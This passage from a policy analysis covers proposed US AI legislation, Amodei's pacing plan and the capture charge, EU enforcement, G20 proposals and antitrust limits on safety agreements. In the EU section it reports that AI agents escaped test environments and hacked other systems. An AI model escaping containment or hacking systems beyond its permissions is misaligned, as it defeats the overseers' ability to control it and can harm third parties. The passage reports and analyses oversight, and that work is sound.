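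Under the draft, CAISI could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. It could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see problems that a visiting auditor would miss, but they can also come to share the company's point of view. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its bank examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, normally moves them within seven years. AI evaluators should probably move every year or two, because a handful of companies will offer them jobs at several times their government salary.

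The draft bill's biggest weakness is its timing. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, when today's best models will probably be well behind the frontier.

In September, ARI and other groups asked the Senate to let government, not companies, set binding safety standards, and to keep stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what they asked for. The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the state laws but sets no binding federal standards. Keeping the state laws removes one of the sponsors' original arguments for the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office had promoted the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

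The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, but some other Republicans support the power to stop a model. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has backed a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

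David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that Anthropic wants rules it can easily meet and its rivals can't. That is plausible for some parts of the plan but not for others:

| Rule | Who would find it hardest |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Small developers without a safety team |
| Outside testing | Small developers, and those that release models for download and can't fix them afterwards |
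| Evaluators inside companies | Developers with no such arrangement; Anthropic already gives METR staff access to internal tools |
| Government power to block training | Whoever plans the riskiest training, usually one of the leaders |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | Whoever gains most from using its newest model in research |

The first three rules would burden smaller companies more. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.3% of the budget of a developer that spends $3.3 billion a year on AI, but 10% of the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million. Exempting smaller companies, as the July FRONTIER Act did for its audits, removes most of the larger companies' advantage.

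The waiting rule could slow Anthropic more than its rivals. If a new model would let Marlow do research at 2.5 times its unaided speed, up from 2 times with the old model, Marlow would lose 75 × 0.5, or about 38 days of unaided progress, during a 75-day wait. A rival whose new model raised its speed from 1.2 to 1.3 times would lose only 7.5 days. METR found that AI has probably helped to double Anthropic's pace, so Anthropic is probably closer to Marlow's position than to the rival's.

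But the result would reverse if the law defined "much stronger" by comparing a model with the same developer's previous one. A company trying to catch up in a single leap would then have to wait, while a leader that improved in small steps might not. Comparing each model with the best one in use anywhere would avoid that.

Sacks could make a stronger case by citing a bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers before Amodei published this plan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the leaked draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. A weak federal law can benefit a developer by preventing a stronger one. Amodei asks for more in his November plan, so Anthropic's lobbying on the three bills will be better evidence of its intentions than the draft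 or the plan.

### The European Commission

The European Commission already has many of the powers that the American bills would create. Since August, it has been able to fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. If a developer's documents don't settle a matter, the Commission can evaluate the model with help from outside experts, then require the developer to reduce a risk or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can also warn the Commission about a model.

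The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to be the first important test. Both companies have disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

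The Commission has a reasonable case for overseeing such testing if an agent ran on a model already on sale, but a much weaker one if it ran on an unreleased research model. It has a case because developers of models with systemic risk must also deal with risks that come from "development", and because it already counts some internal use as putting a model on the market. Some lawyers nevertheless argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach.

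If the Commission loses that argument, European law will do little to restrict agents during the period when developers know least about them. EU governments could amend the Act, but that would take years.

### Across borders

A national regulator can't easily oversee a model that a foreign company trains and people worldwide use. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill.

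The G20 is a good place to start because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors, so the Compact will probably consist of promises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that international meetings have moved away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. Burnham will have to reverse that trend with no power to compel the other members.

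A modest agreement on incidents could still help. Each country could name one office to receive urgent reports, and all could accept the same form. A shared list of these offices would cost almost nothing and could have saved most of the nine days that OpenAI's Medicare warning took to reach the Australian prime minister's office.

Countries could also accept one another's audits. If American, British and European regulators each required a six-week review, Marlow would need 18 weeks to complete them one after another but only six if each accepted the others' results. But Marlow could then choose the most lenient regulator. Aviation regulators have long relied on one another's approvals, but after the 737 MAX crashes, Europe's regulator insisted on its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An AI agreement should likewise let a country repeat any test it doubts.

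Google DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis proposed a more ambitious plan in a 2023 interview with *The Guardian*. It would begin with a scientific panel like the one on climate change, add an international laboratory for AI safety research, and perhaps eventually create a body that audits AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits nuclear programmes. The early steps are realistic, but the last would require rival governments to admit inspectors, and the compute checks those inspectors would need, described earlier, aren't ready.

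A body without inspectors can still put pressure on governments. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes non-binding rules against money laundering. Its members review one another's laws and publish a list of countries that fall short, and banks treat those countries with more suspicion. Members of the Manchester Compact could publish similar reviews, and large customers could avoid models from countries that failed the reviews.

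### What developers can agree among themselves

Developers could agree on rules faster than governments could impose them, but antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

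The subscribers will need to show that the companies agreed to something. Several chief executives can share an opinion without making a deal, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. The legal risk would be much greater if all four privately promised to delay their next models, since customers would get fewer new products and less competition.

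A safety motive doesn't excuse an agreement that suppresses competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous work. Companies can also be liable for manipulating a standards body's vote. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's meeting with their own recruits, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. A plastic conduit manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court upheld its victory in 1988. If leading AI developers wrote a test that shut out models with downloadable weights, they could expect a similar lawsuit.

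Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses and chose whom to ask, so the responses may not reflect the views of the whole profession, but the advice is sensible. Developers can already share test methods and warnings about security holes at fairly low legal risk, and a company can ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned joint project.

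Guidance wouldn't be enough to protect an agreement to slow down, because officials can't promise that private plaintiffs won't sue. A law requiring every developer to wait 60 days would avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't need a deal with its rivals.
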